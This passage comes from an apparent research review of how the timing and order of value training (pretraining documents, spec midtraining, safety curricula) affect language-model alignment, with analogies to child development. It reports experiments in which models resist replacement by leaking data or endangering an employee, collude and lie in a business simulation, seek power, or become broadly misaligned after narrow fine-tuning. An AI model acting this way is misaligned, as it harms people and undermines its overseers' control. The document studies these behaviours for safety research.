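After post-training, training on the documents only in the final phase worked almost as well as training on them throughout, with about a tenth of the data. The gap of two percentage points is small enough to be chance. When the prompt described the models as helpful, honest and harmless, the results were nearly identical, at 9.3% and 9.4%. On the questions without matching documents, the gap was three points in favour of training on the documents throughout.

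Tice and colleagues also trained models on text from which they had removed most discussion of AI. For these models, the result on the main questions was reversed. The rate was 15.6% with the documents included throughout training and 11.9% with them included only in the final phase. But including them throughout did better with each of the three other prompts they tried.

The midtraining models read as many documents as the final-phase models, and read them earlier, but chose the misaligned action much more often. Neither "earlier is better" nor "later is better" explains this. Training each model took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so Tice and colleagues trained only one for each condition. Their error bars cover only different ways of presenting the questions, so some of the differences between conditions could be accidents of a single run.

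Timing made a larger difference with documents about badly behaved AI. After post-training, models trained on these documents only in midtraining or the final phase chose the misaligned action about 45% of the time. The model trained on them throughout did so 26.9% of the time, less often than the model trained with no added documents. Early training on many bad examples therefore didn't leave this model with a lasting tendency to copy them. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

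### Keeping the amount of data the same

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating timing from dose. The experiment, which Aydin also worked on, tests part of Aydin and colleagues' plan to train a model on the reflections of a single "I".

The team first wrote a constitution, a list of 35 principles on subjects such as harm, honesty and power. A language model then used it to write short first-person comments on about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Half of the selected text came from documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful, and half from harmless ones. Each comment followed a marker that would later introduce the assistant's replies, to help the model being trained connect the voice in the comments with its own role.

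The main models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. One model's training data included the comments throughout pretraining, while another's included the same comments only in a final stage. Both models then trained on the same 300,000 conversations, with answers written to fit the constitution.

Minder and colleagues tested the models on dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug, and must either report them or hide them so that patients can still get the drug. The model trained on the comments throughout chose the risky option less often than the model trained on them only late, by about 19 percentage points. It also scored about 14 points higher on difficult questions about applying the constitution. The late comments made little difference to either score. When the team ranked what the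 models seemed to value, truthfulness and justice came top for the model with early comments, and learning and creativity for the one with late comments.

Introducing the comments early did not improve every result. The late model was at least as good as the early one at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The model trained without any comments performed best on dilemmas about whether an AI should resist correction by humans.

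The benefit of early comments also depended on model scale and post-training. In smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens, the advantage on the dilemmas was only about 4 points. Even in the larger models, most of the benefit appeared only after post-training. Before post-training, the model with early comments got 52.1% of the constitution questions right, compared with 49.3% for a model with no comments. Afterwards, the scores were 66.7% and 55.2%. When the team used ordinary post-training answers instead of ones that fitted the constitution, the advantage on the dilemmas largely disappeared.

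One test suggests that the early comments did more than prepare the model for post-training. The team removed every post-training example that cited certain principles. The model trained with early comments still cited those principles, at about a fifth of its usual rate, while the model trained without comments never did. The model with early comments must have learned the principles in pretraining and carried them over into its role as an assistant.

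This is the best of the three experiments for judging timing, because the early and late models were trained on the same comments. But the early models also saw the comments scattered through ordinary text, while the late models saw them in a concentrated block, during which the learning rate fell to zero. *The Finetuner's Fallacy (2026)* argues that scattering specialised material through general text helps a model generalise from it instead of memorising it. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the mixing.

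Minder and colleagues also used a single training run for each condition. They scored the models by the probabilities they assigned to the listed options, because models this small often hedged or refused when writing freely. The results therefore show which listed action a model assigns the highest probability, but do not show what it would do in practice.

### Why the results differ

The three experiments gave different results on the best time to introduce value data, partly because they measured different things. Sam and colleagues mainly tested whether models complied with harmful requests, while Tice and colleagues tested which action a model would choose in a dilemma. Minder and colleagues tested both on the same models and found that early data was better for the dilemmas, while late data was enough for resisting jailbreaks. A developer could therefore reach a different conclusion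 about timing by choosing a different test.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Tice and colleagues also used dilemmas and found that late documents worked nearly as well. The amount of data doesn't explain the disagreement either. Their models trained on documents throughout saw about eleven times as many as the models given them late, but gained little from the extra documents. Minder and colleagues gave their early and late models the same amount, and the early one did much better.

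The kind of material may matter more. Tice and colleagues' documents described situations very like those in the test questions, so training on many of them at the end may have worked like revision before an exam. When the team instead used uplifting fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a kindly AI companion, the models improved much less. Minder and colleagues' comments were about whatever the model was reading, so it had to generalise further to apply them to a dilemma about AI. That could need longer exposure and more varied contexts, but no experiment has directly compared the two kinds of material.

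The learning rate probably affected the results too. By the end of pretraining, Tice and colleagues had reduced it to 4% of its peak. They raised it to three quarters of the peak for midtraining, let it fall to zero, then raised it to three quarters again for the final phase. The model could therefore still change considerably when it was trained on the last documents. Such documents also made up half of the text in that phase, compared with about 1% in midtraining. Either difference could explain why the final phase worked better than midtraining with the same number of documents.

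Post-training is another likely cause. Minder and colleagues saw the full benefit of early data only when the post-training answers matched it. Tice and colleagues' post-training did not match their documents, which may have hidden an advantage of starting early. Researchers could check this by giving Tice and colleagues' models new post-training that dealt with deception and power-seeking.

### Whether models return to what they learned in pretraining

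One reason to put value data in pretraining is the hope that its effects will survive later training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) give some support for this in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They found that an aligned model tends to drift back towards its pretrained behaviour when developers fine-tune it on further data. They call this elasticity and divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. Rebound is a more thoroughly aligned model's tendency to return to that behaviour faster when later training pushes against the alignment.

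Ji and colleagues base their explanation on the fact that a model that predicts a text well can also be used to compress it. Suppose a model has learned from a large pretraining dataset and from an alignment dataset that is *k* times smaller, and then learns from a little new data. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the model's fit to the alignment data worsens roughly *k* times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. They compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

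The theorem assumes that the model learns all the data together, with each dataset weighted by its size, so putting the alignment data first would make no difference. If the theory is right, pretraining may have a lasting influence mainly because it uses so much data.

In Ji and colleagues' experiments, performance fell quickly during further fine-tuning, then much more slowly once the model was close to its pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises their evidence for rebound, in which models trained on more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster when later trained on bad ones.

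Later experiments have not always found this drift. Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models mostly kept their post-training level of misalignment instead of returning to their level at the end of pretraining. The two results may be compatible, because the new data, unlike the bad examples, didn't push against the models' alignment.

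Minder and colleagues trained their finished models further on chemistry. Every model got worse at applying the constitution and at the dilemmas, but those trained on the comments throughout pretraining stayed ahead. Resistance to harmful requests was much less durable. On one test, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early comments gave no clear protection. Replaying safety examples equal to 5% of the chemistry data restored the models' resistance and most of their performance on the other tests, whether or not they had been trained on the comments early.

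Early data also did not protect models against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in many other situations. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned four of their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and no kind of pretraining consistently reduced the problem. One model's pretraining had included text about well-behaved AI throughout. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, it recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

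## Teaching reasons before behaviour and easy cases before hard ones

Developers can also order lessons during midtraining and post-training, which cost far less to repeat than pretraining. Researchers have tried explaining a set of values to a model before showing it examples, and training it on easy examples before hard ones. Both methods teach a given set of norms without placing one norm before another. A smaller group of experiments comes closer to ordering the norms themselves by training models on two values in both orders.

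### Explaining a value before demonstrating it

Examples of good behaviour often fit more than one motive. An assistant that declines to read a colleague's email might respect privacy or fear getting caught, and a model that learns from the example could learn either motive.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) try to settle such ambiguities in advance. A model spec is a document in which a developer sets out how a model should behave and why. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, generated many documents discussing a spec and trained a pretrained model to predict their text. They then fine-tuned the model on conversations in which an assistant follows the spec.

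In their simplest demonstration, one copy of a small Llama model was trained on documents that explained an assistant's taste in cheese by its belief that good things should be affordable. Another copy was trained on documents that explained the same taste by pride in American culture. Both copies were then trained on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed this taste, for example by preferring cream cheese to Brie. The first model then favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Because the conversations were the same, the difference must have come from the documents.

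In a harder test, the model acted as a company's email agent. It discovered that it might be replaced, which it could prevent by leaking data or endangering an employee. The spec explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning conversations were single exchanges that looked nothing like the test. The table shows how often the models took a harmful action, averaged over four training runs.

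| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Models already trained on the documents also needed between 10 and 60 times fewer examples to reach the same rate of harmful actions. On Qwen3, however, this advantage almost disappeared with very many examples that included written reasoning.

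Some of the benefit seems to come from the reasons themselves. Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five rules: one with only the rules, one that also explained them, and one that instead added detailed subrules to match the length of the explanations. With only the rules, Qwen2.5 misinterpreted its safety policies to justify harmful actions 20% of the time. Subrules reduced this to 12% and explanations to 2%.

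None of this establishes that reasons have to come first. Anthropic's post on the method reports no model trained on the examples before the documents, or on both mixed together. According to a summary in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that examples which explain why a response is right work better than examples which only show the right action. That comparison doesn't test the order, because the examples with explanations give the reason and the behaviour together.

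In one comparison, Baines and colleagues placed the documents either before general instruction training or after 90% of it, but examples of the task itself came last in both cases.

They also tested whether the documents really change what a model learns from the examples. The documents might simply teach the value directly, in which case the examples would add nothing to their effect. To find out, the team trained six models on the cheese material with and without each ingredient, and calculated

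(T_both − T_examples) − (T_documents − T_neither),

where T is how strongly a model expresses the value. The first bracket is what the documents add when examples follow, and the second is what they add when no examples follow. A positive result means that the documents made the examples more effective, which is a form of dependence, though between explanation and behaviour instead of between two norms.

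Of the twelve results from six models and two values, six were clearly positive, one was borderline and five were indistinguishable from zero. Three of the models trained on the documents about America were more pro-American without the cheese conversations than with them. Each result came from a single training run, so the dependence looks real in some models but unreliable.

### How well the reasons survive

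Baines and colleagues studied durability in an invented trading world, where an AI clerk assigns crews to shipping runs. The clerk can hire the cheapest crew or follow a charter that ranks crews by rules, such as who has had the fewest runs this year. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens of midtraining text about clerks who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter's top-ranked crew was also the cheapest.

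When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, compared with 37% for a model whose midtraining text was unrelated. The documents had settled the ambiguity, as in the cheese experiment. But when the team replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Increasing the midtraining data to a billion tokens raised this to only 17%.

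Those 164 examples were the only ones in the fine-tuning data that distinguished the two motives, which may be why they had so much influence. In conversation, the model trained on them still described and endorsed the charter about as well as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would have missed the change.

The email-agent result held up somewhat better. When Baines and colleagues repeated that experiment with Qwen2.5, the rate of harmful actions was 6% after training on documents and examples. It rose to 31% when 2% of the examples contradicted the spec, compared with 65% for a model that had read no documents. With 20% contradictory examples, even the model that had read the documents returned to its rate before any alignment training.

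Explanations also did less for rules that no example demonstrated. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, the documents raised GLM's compliance from 19% to 53% and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. Part of the documents' effect came from the worked cases they contained. In a smaller Gemma model trained on ambiguous examples, the usual documents raised charter-following from 22% to 65%, but documents that described the charter without worked cases raised it only to 37%. Much of what looks like teaching reasons first may therefore be teaching behaviour through worked cases.

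In a separate experiment with an invented programming language, fine-tuning models on some of the language's rules made them less likely to follow the others. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model followed the rules not shown in the fine-tuning examples 48% of the time after midtraining, and 9% of the time after fine-tuning on 1,024 examples.

Later training can also weaken a value without contradicting it. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), a small Llama model scored 77% on a test of compassion towards animals after training on about 3,000 documents that linked concern for animals with good outcomes. Training on questions and answers gave 40%, but the comparison favours the documents, which contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens. The documents' advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training.

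OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a similar loss in a model about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers trained copies on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI, then gave each copy reasoning training on mathematics, code and similar problems. Afterwards, the copies still differed in the expected direction on questions close to the documents, but they did not differ consistently in ordinary chat or significantly, on average, in agentic tasks. The pipeline included no safety training, so no later stage taught the model to act on the documents.

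Explanations thus appear to last best when later examples support them. Baines and colleagues note that the effects in Kutasov and colleagues' work persisted through reinforcement learning. In their own trading world, after reinforcement learning on ambiguous cases, models that had read the charter differed by only 8 percentage points from models that hadn't, and both mostly chose profit. When they let a model reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter but still hired the cheaper crew.

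### From easy refusals to hard ones

The best evidence for an easy-first order in safety training comes from *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026). Its method, Staged-Competence, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of post-training. DPO uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt with one answer marked as better and another as worse. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and measures progress against a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model. Once this relative probability is well above the reference model's, the pair has little further effect.

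Staged-Competence puts the pairs in order as follows:

1. Have the model answer every prompt before safety training.
2. Measure how close in meaning its answer is to the safe answer and to the unsafe one. The pair is easy if the model's answer is much closer to the safe one.
3. Sort all the pairs from easy to hard and cut the list into three equal buckets.
4. Train on the first bucket, starting with its easiest 1% and gradually widening the pool. The pool covers about half the bucket after a quarter of the steps and 71% of it halfway through.
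5. Make the trained model the new reference and move on to the next bucket. This resets the measure of progress, so the new pairs start with their full effect.

A case is "easy" here if the model already tends to respond the right way. It need not be morally simple or something a child could understand, and the order from easy to hard can differ between models.

Kumar and colleagues used three models from which other developers had removed the safety training. To separate the effects of the method's parts, they compared the full method with ordinary DPO and three simpler curricula. The table shows the rate of harmful responses, averaged over three sets of unfamiliar prompts and three training runs.

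| Method | Order of pairs | New reference between stages | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Shuffled | No | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% | 23.5% |
| Sequential | Easy to hard | No | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% |
| Sqrt-Competence | Widening pool | No | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% | 13.9% |
| Curri-DPO | Three buckets, each shuffled | Yes | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 19.1% |
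| Staged-Competence | Three buckets, each with a widening pool | Yes | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 9.9% |

The full method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* cut harmful responses by 13.6 percentage points and the success rate of five kinds of jailbreak from 37.4% to 20.9%. An earlier abstract of the paper gave the reductions as 16% and 20%.

Sorting the pairs from easy to hard accounts for only about four of those 13.6 points. The widening pool contributed much more, but it changes how often each pair is used as well as the order. If each batch is a random draw from the current pool, the easiest pairs in a bucket come up about twice as often as average, while the hardest almost never come up because they enter the pool only at the end. Some of the gain could therefore come from training less on the hardest pairs. To separate this effect from the effect of order, researchers would need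 to shuffle the pairs while keeping the frequencies that the widening pool produces.

None of the five methods presents pairs from hard to easy either, so the small benefit of sorting might come only from grouping similar pairs together.

The advantage of Staged-Competence grew with model size, from 1.6 points in a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to 29 points in one with 8 billion. In the pretraining experiments, by contrast, larger models had generally been less sensitive to order. The new pattern is based on one run per size, and it arises mainly because ordinary DPO did worse in the larger models. Models that kept their original safety training had little room to improve.

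Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, report that a curriculum based on difficulty also improves reward models, which score answers during post-training.

### Starting at Kohlberg's last stage

Endo's experiments with Kohlberg's stages trained every model directly on sixth-stage answers, although the method's name, Vertical Moral Growth, suggests a developmental order. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and Endo fine-tuned each model on them, then used DPO to train it to prefer them to its own first attempts. A developmental version would have trained one model on third-stage answers, then fourth-stage ones, and so on up to the sixth, and compared it with a model trained only on sixth-stage answers.

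The 2025 abstract, *Vertical Moral Growth*, reports that the method reduced GPT-4o's deception by 80%, but the later paper shows that this figure applies only to the Japanese test. The abstract also reports catastrophic forgetting in the larger Llama model, whereas the later paper finds no loss of general usefulness. The evidence for that finding is a qualitative comparison of answers to 15 everyday questions, which could easily miss such a loss.

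Endo's models were trained on principled answers to dilemmas, with no examples of a model resisting an instruction to deceive. Some of them could argue from principle and still deceive, which is unsurprising given how weakly Baines and colleagues' models followed rules they had seen explained but not demonstrated. One Qwen3 model began a plan for gaining power with a call for respect for all life.

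### Harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty in both orders

Developers often say that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, but no published experiment appears to have trained a model on all three in every possible order. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on one objective and then another, and repeated the experiment with the order reversed.

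The researchers took preference pairs about harmlessness and helpfulness from two existing datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and pairs about honesty and following instructions from a third, UltraFeedback. After each stage, they tested the model on both objectives. Each score is the share of test pairs on which the trained model favoured the better answer more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no overall change.

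| Collection and order | First objective, after stage 1 | First objective, after stage 2 | Second objective, after stage 1 | Second objective, after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, then helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% | 38.1% | 57.8% |
| HH-RLHF: helpful, then harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% | 41.1% | 59.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, then helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% | 51.4% | 58.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, then harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% | 73.5% | 95.4% |
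| UltraFeedback: instructions, then honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% | 84.3% | 86.0% |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instructions | 82.4% | 84.1% | 85.8% | 87.9% |

If learning one value prepared a model for another, its score on the second should rise before it is trained on the second. In HH-RLHF, training on harmlessness alone instead lowered the helpfulness score to 38.1%, and training on helpfulness alone lowered the harmlessness score to 41.1%. The second stage of training then undid part of what the model had learned in the first.

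In UltraFeedback, training a model on either instruction-following or honesty improved the other about as much as the one it was trained on. Training on instruction-following even produced a slightly higher honesty score (84.3%) than training on honesty did (82.4%). Bhandari and colleagues point out that the two sets of pairs reward overlapping qualities, so the model may have learned to prefer good answers in general. Because each objective helped the other about equally, this result gives no reason to teach either one first.

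The final scores offer a little support for putting harmlessness first. In HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, the model that started with harmlessness scored higher on both objectives. However, the largest gap was 2.4 percentage points, and each order had only one training run and at most about 1,000 test pairs. Honesty scored about two points higher when it was trained second. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

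The scores also measure how the model ranks answers someone else wrote, which may not match what it would write itself. The PKU-SafeRLHF scores need particular caution. Kumar and colleagues judged even the preferred answer unsafe in 82% of the pairs they examined from that collection, and a model can learn to prefer the less harmful of two harmful answers without becoming safe.

In these experiments, the gradients for the two objectives were almost at right angles in every case, so the forgetting didn't seem to come from the second stage simply reversing the first. Order could still have an effect. In the earlier two-step calculation, that effect depends on how each step changes the next gradient, and a step can change the next gradient even when the two gradients start at right angles.

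Engineers who train models on several values in turn mostly worry that later training will undo earlier training. *SPO* (2024) adds a term to the second round of training that penalises the model for losing what it learned in the first. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, restrict each new round to changes that should barely affect the values already taught, and report an average gain of about 14% over the best competing methods on helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together. Both methods aim to stop the values from interfering with one another, whereas the developmental proposal needs the earlier value to make the later one easier to learn.

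## Whether models resemble children in the ways that matter

Without a direct test, the case for teaching models norms in the order children learn them depends on an analogy between the two. Such an analogy is sound only if both sides share the features that produce the result. A drug that cures an infected mouse by killing bacteria will probably help an infected person too, because the same bacteria infect both. But if the drug works by blocking an enzyme that only mice have, it won't help people, however similar the two species are in other ways.

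Models and children both learn from examples and apply what they learn to new cases, but these similarities support copying the child's order only if they help explain why that order works for children. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute who studies the safety of brain-like AI, describes two ways of arguing from people to machines in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, last revised in January 2026. Under the first, anything true of people would also be true of a machine that fell within the human range in every respect. Byrnes expects no machine to fit that description, which leaves the second, harder argument. It requires researchers to work out how innate drives and experience combine to produce moral intuitions in people, and then design a machine with the ingredients that matter.

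### Possible causes of the child's order

Five things could help to produce the order in which children acquire norms.

| Possible cause | In a child | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Maturation | The brain grows and changes for years | The network usually stays the same size throughout training |
| What the learner hears or reads | Mostly simple speech, often about what is happening at the time | Adult writing on every subject from the first batch |
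| Self-interest | Being fair can cost the child sweets | Predicting a fair act costs no more than predicting an unfair one |
| Correction | Comes from people the child depends on | Comes from an algorithm that changes the network directly |
| Dependence between concepts | Telling a lie from a mistake requires an idea of what the speaker believes | The same |

Maturation has no real counterpart in a model. Developers can change how a network learns over time, for example by lowering the learning rate or adding longer documents late in training, but they are free to change the timing of these steps.

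The language children and models learn from is a better candidate for a shared cause of the order in which they acquire norms, since parents and writers may both say more about violence than about unfair shares. But that would only help developers predict the order in models, and wouldn't give them a reason to change it. The circumstances of learning also differ, since a toddler often hears "don't hit" just after hitting someone, with the victim crying nearby, while a model has only the text.

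Self-interest probably explains much of the delay between knowing a norm and following it, as with the Boston children who said they should share their stickers equally years before they did so. According to *Alignment is social*, the fundamental alignment problem of human societies is getting self-interested people to act for the good of others. That problem doesn't arise in pretraining, because a model's loss depends only on how well it predicts the next word.

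Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, comes closer to giving it a stake in the outcome. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions a simulation in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. The model colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to reduce its costs. If children's slow progress from endorsing norms to following them has a counterpart in models, it is more likely to appear in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

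Models are corrected like children in one respect, because post-training often rewards answers that people approve of. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reinforcement and punishment since early in human history. But children also depend on the people who correct them. The psychologist Alison Gopnik points out in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas* that human young are exceptionally needy and rely on caregivers for food as well as help with learning. She also thinks caregivers should leave children free to change or even reject the values they pass on. A developer who wants a model with dependable values may not want to give it that freedom.

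### Telling a lie from a mistake

Dependence between concepts is the best candidate for a cause that children and models share, because it can follow from the concepts themselves. Suppose Anna tells Ben that a sweet is under the red cup when it is under the blue one. She is lying if she watched someone move it and wants to keep it for herself, but mistaken if she was out of the room when it was moved.

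Anna's words and the position of the sweet are the same in both versions, so a learner that considers only those two things has to give the same verdict each time. If half of the stories it judges are lies and half are mistakes, it will be right only half the time. To do better, it has to represent where Anna *thinks* the sweet is. This is true of any learner, child or network, so the analogy needs no further support on this point.

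A model can sometimes distinguish lies from mistakes by vocabulary alone. Stories about lies often contain words like "secretly", and stories about mistakes contain words like "accidentally". A model that used only those clues would seem to understand lying until it was given a story without them.

Developers may not need to teach models about belief before they teach them about lying. Marks and colleagues describe a story that a model completed after pretraining alone. In it, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he writes a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that continuing such a story requires modeling what both characters believe and want. The model may have been following a familiar plot, but this one example suggests that models can learn to track beliefs from text presented in shuffled order.

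Understanding honesty depends on understanding belief, rather than harm. A learner does need to understand harm to judge which lies are worse, for example to see why a lie that gets someone sacked is worse than a polite lie about a present. But understanding harm can also depend on understanding honesty, since a learner can't fully understand the harm in fraud without knowing what deception is.

Understanding fairness doesn't seem to require a concept of harm or deception. To see that giving one child three crackers and another child one is unequal, a learner has to compare amounts. To see that it is unfair, the learner also needs some idea of what each child is entitled to, but nobody has to be hurt or deceived. Harm, fairness and honesty therefore don't form a single sequence in which each concept depends on the one before it.

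### Values built from earlier values

The strongest case for the analogy rests on a general account of how learners acquire values. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022, and *Shard Theory* describes it as a research programme on how an agent's history of reinforcement shapes the values it learns. The theory covers people as well as AI systems.

When a toddler drinks juice, the sugar triggers a reward signal in the brain, which strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led to the drink. After many repetitions, the toddler has a "shard", a learned influence on decisions that becomes active when juice is around and makes the toddler more likely to plan to get some. Praise for comforting a friend could build another shard in the same way. As the child grows, the shards compete to influence its plans, and so affect what it does and what gets reinforced next. A child who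 already likes comforting others may spend more time with friends, and so have more chances to learn about fairness.

That would be a reason for order to matter, because early values would help produce later ones. Shard theorists add that humans are the only known general intelligences that learn human values. Anyone who thinks reinforcement can't give a machine good values therefore has to explain why something like it works in people.

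However, early values can influence later learning in this way only if the learner's choices affect what it learns from. In pretraining, developers choose the text, so a model that has learned to favour kindness doesn't get kinder documents. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers, so its existing tendencies affect which behaviour gets rewarded. Shard theory therefore gives more reason to care about the order of lessons in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

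Asked on the podcast AXRP (2023) why shard theorists weren't trying to imitate childhood, Pope said the usual combination of pretraining and reinforcement learning already resembles human learning in the important ways. Pope thought making it more like the brain would either change little or make AI less safe. A person can adopt a new moral philosophy just by thinking, with no outward sign, whereas GPT-4's parameters changed only when its developers trained it on text they could inspect.

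That example also points to a gap in shard theory. In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compares the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience and finds that it neglects top-down influences on what people value. If someone can reach a general principle through reflection and apply it everywhere, the order in which they learned particular norms may matter less.

### The drives that children start with

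Byrnes's main objection to raising an AI like a child is that how children turn out depends heavily on their innate drives. Byrnes divides the brain into two systems, which Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* explains in terms of machine learning. One system learns from experience, much as a neural network does. The other is mostly hardwired and sets the goals and reward signals for the first system's learning. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes traces compassion, norm-following and the sense of justice to innate reactions in this second system.

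On this view, good values require both suitable social instincts and suitable experience. Byrnes notes that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes, and that some of these cases ended in serious injuries. He also quotes with approval Yudkowsky, who makes the same point by comparing upbringing to a detached lever.

Scott Viteri argues in *Nature < Nurture for AIs* that training matters more than design in a sufficiently capable AI. Accurate image classifiers tend to develop the same curve detectors, and Viteri expects values to converge in a similar way, because large-scale cooperation is useful to any advanced civilisation. Viteri thinks that even octopuses that had invented language models would have reasonably human values.

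Byrnes replied in the comments that a text predictor can't have a human-like childhood. If a mother said "How are" and stopped, the model would finish her sentence instead of answering her. If it had an internal hunger signal, it would learn to ignore it, because the signal wouldn't help predict what other people will say. Children also play with one another because they want to. Viteri agreed that programmers have to build something in, but thought they could do it lightly, by changing how the model interacts with its surroundings.

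The drive most relevant to norms is what Byrnes calls Approval Reward. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes explains that people feel good when someone they are paying attention to seems pleased with them. Just imagining that person's reaction feels similar, so people can take pride in following a norm when nobody is watching. Byrnes doubts that ordinary rewards would have the same effect on a robot. If a programmer secretly pressed a reward button whenever they noticed the robot following a rule, Byrnes expects that the robot would learn to want people to *notice* it following rules.

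Drives like these could also explain why one norm comes before another. A reader commenting on Byrnes's post *Social drives 2* suggested that sympathy might explain why people began to enforce norms against harm. Enforcement might then have spread to norms that don't concern harm, such as rules about dress, or those might need another explanation. The reader was unsure, and was discussing how people came to enforce norms, not the order in which children learn them. But if sympathy is also why children learn norms against harm first, a model without sympathy might gain nothing from learning them in that order.

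Psychologists disagree about how much of the human capacity for norms is innate. Heyes's *Rethinking Norm Psychology* rejects the view that people inherit mechanisms specialised for processing norms, and argues for an explanation based on cultural evolution. Westra and Andrews's *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* describes some theories that appeal to prediction and reinforcement, and others that appeal to shared intentions or special adaptations. Models also learn by prediction and reinforcement, so the analogy with children would be stronger if children turned out to acquire norms mainly in these ways.

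Byrnes's objection is also weaker for language models than for machines that learn from rewards alone. Language models imitate people, and Byrnes accepts that they behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward. Some researchers doubt that this behaviour will last as models become more capable, and Byrnes takes no side. If it lasts, a model could respond to a lesson much as a child would, without the drive that makes the child respond.

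Byrnes thinks an AI that kept learning in the real world would probably drift towards whatever suited its drives, as grown children often do after they leave home. But people from different cultures keep different ideas of a good life, and an AI might make its early desires permanent by modifying itself, so Byrnes still considers its early experience worth planning. Byrnes doubts that a human family is the best setting for that experience, partly because a fast enough machine could go through 20 years of it in a week.

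### Selecting a whole character

Children seem to acquire values over years, but an AI assistant may acquire many of them together. According to Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, a network learns to imitate the people and fictional characters in its training text during pretraining. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant.

In the formal version, set out in *The persona selection model*, pretraining gives the network a probability for each character the assistant might be. Every example in post-training is evidence that changes those probabilities:

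new probability ∝ old probability × chance that this character would give this answer

Suppose the network initially assigns a 90% probability to the assistant being conscientious and 10% to its being a saboteur. A conscientious assistant would write insecure code 1% of the time, and a saboteur 30% of the time. After one example of insecure code, the conscientious assistant has a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and the saboteur 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so the probability of a saboteur rises to 0.03 / 0.039, or about 77%. The saboteur also differs from the conscientious assistant in many other ways, and the network's behaviour shifts in those ways too. These numbers are invented, but they show how a few examples about code could change a model's behaviour in other situations.

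In experiments on emergent misalignment by Betley and colleagues, models trained to write insecure code in response to simple requests went on to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that a helpful assistant might also write insecure code when asked for it. They compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

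Studies of models' internal activations point to the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o's activations that strongly controls emergent misalignment and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Lu and colleagues found that models represent the assistant as similar to helpful human professionals, along a dimension that already exists before post-training. If that is right, developers select a character who is already an adult, so they have no childhood stages to arrange.

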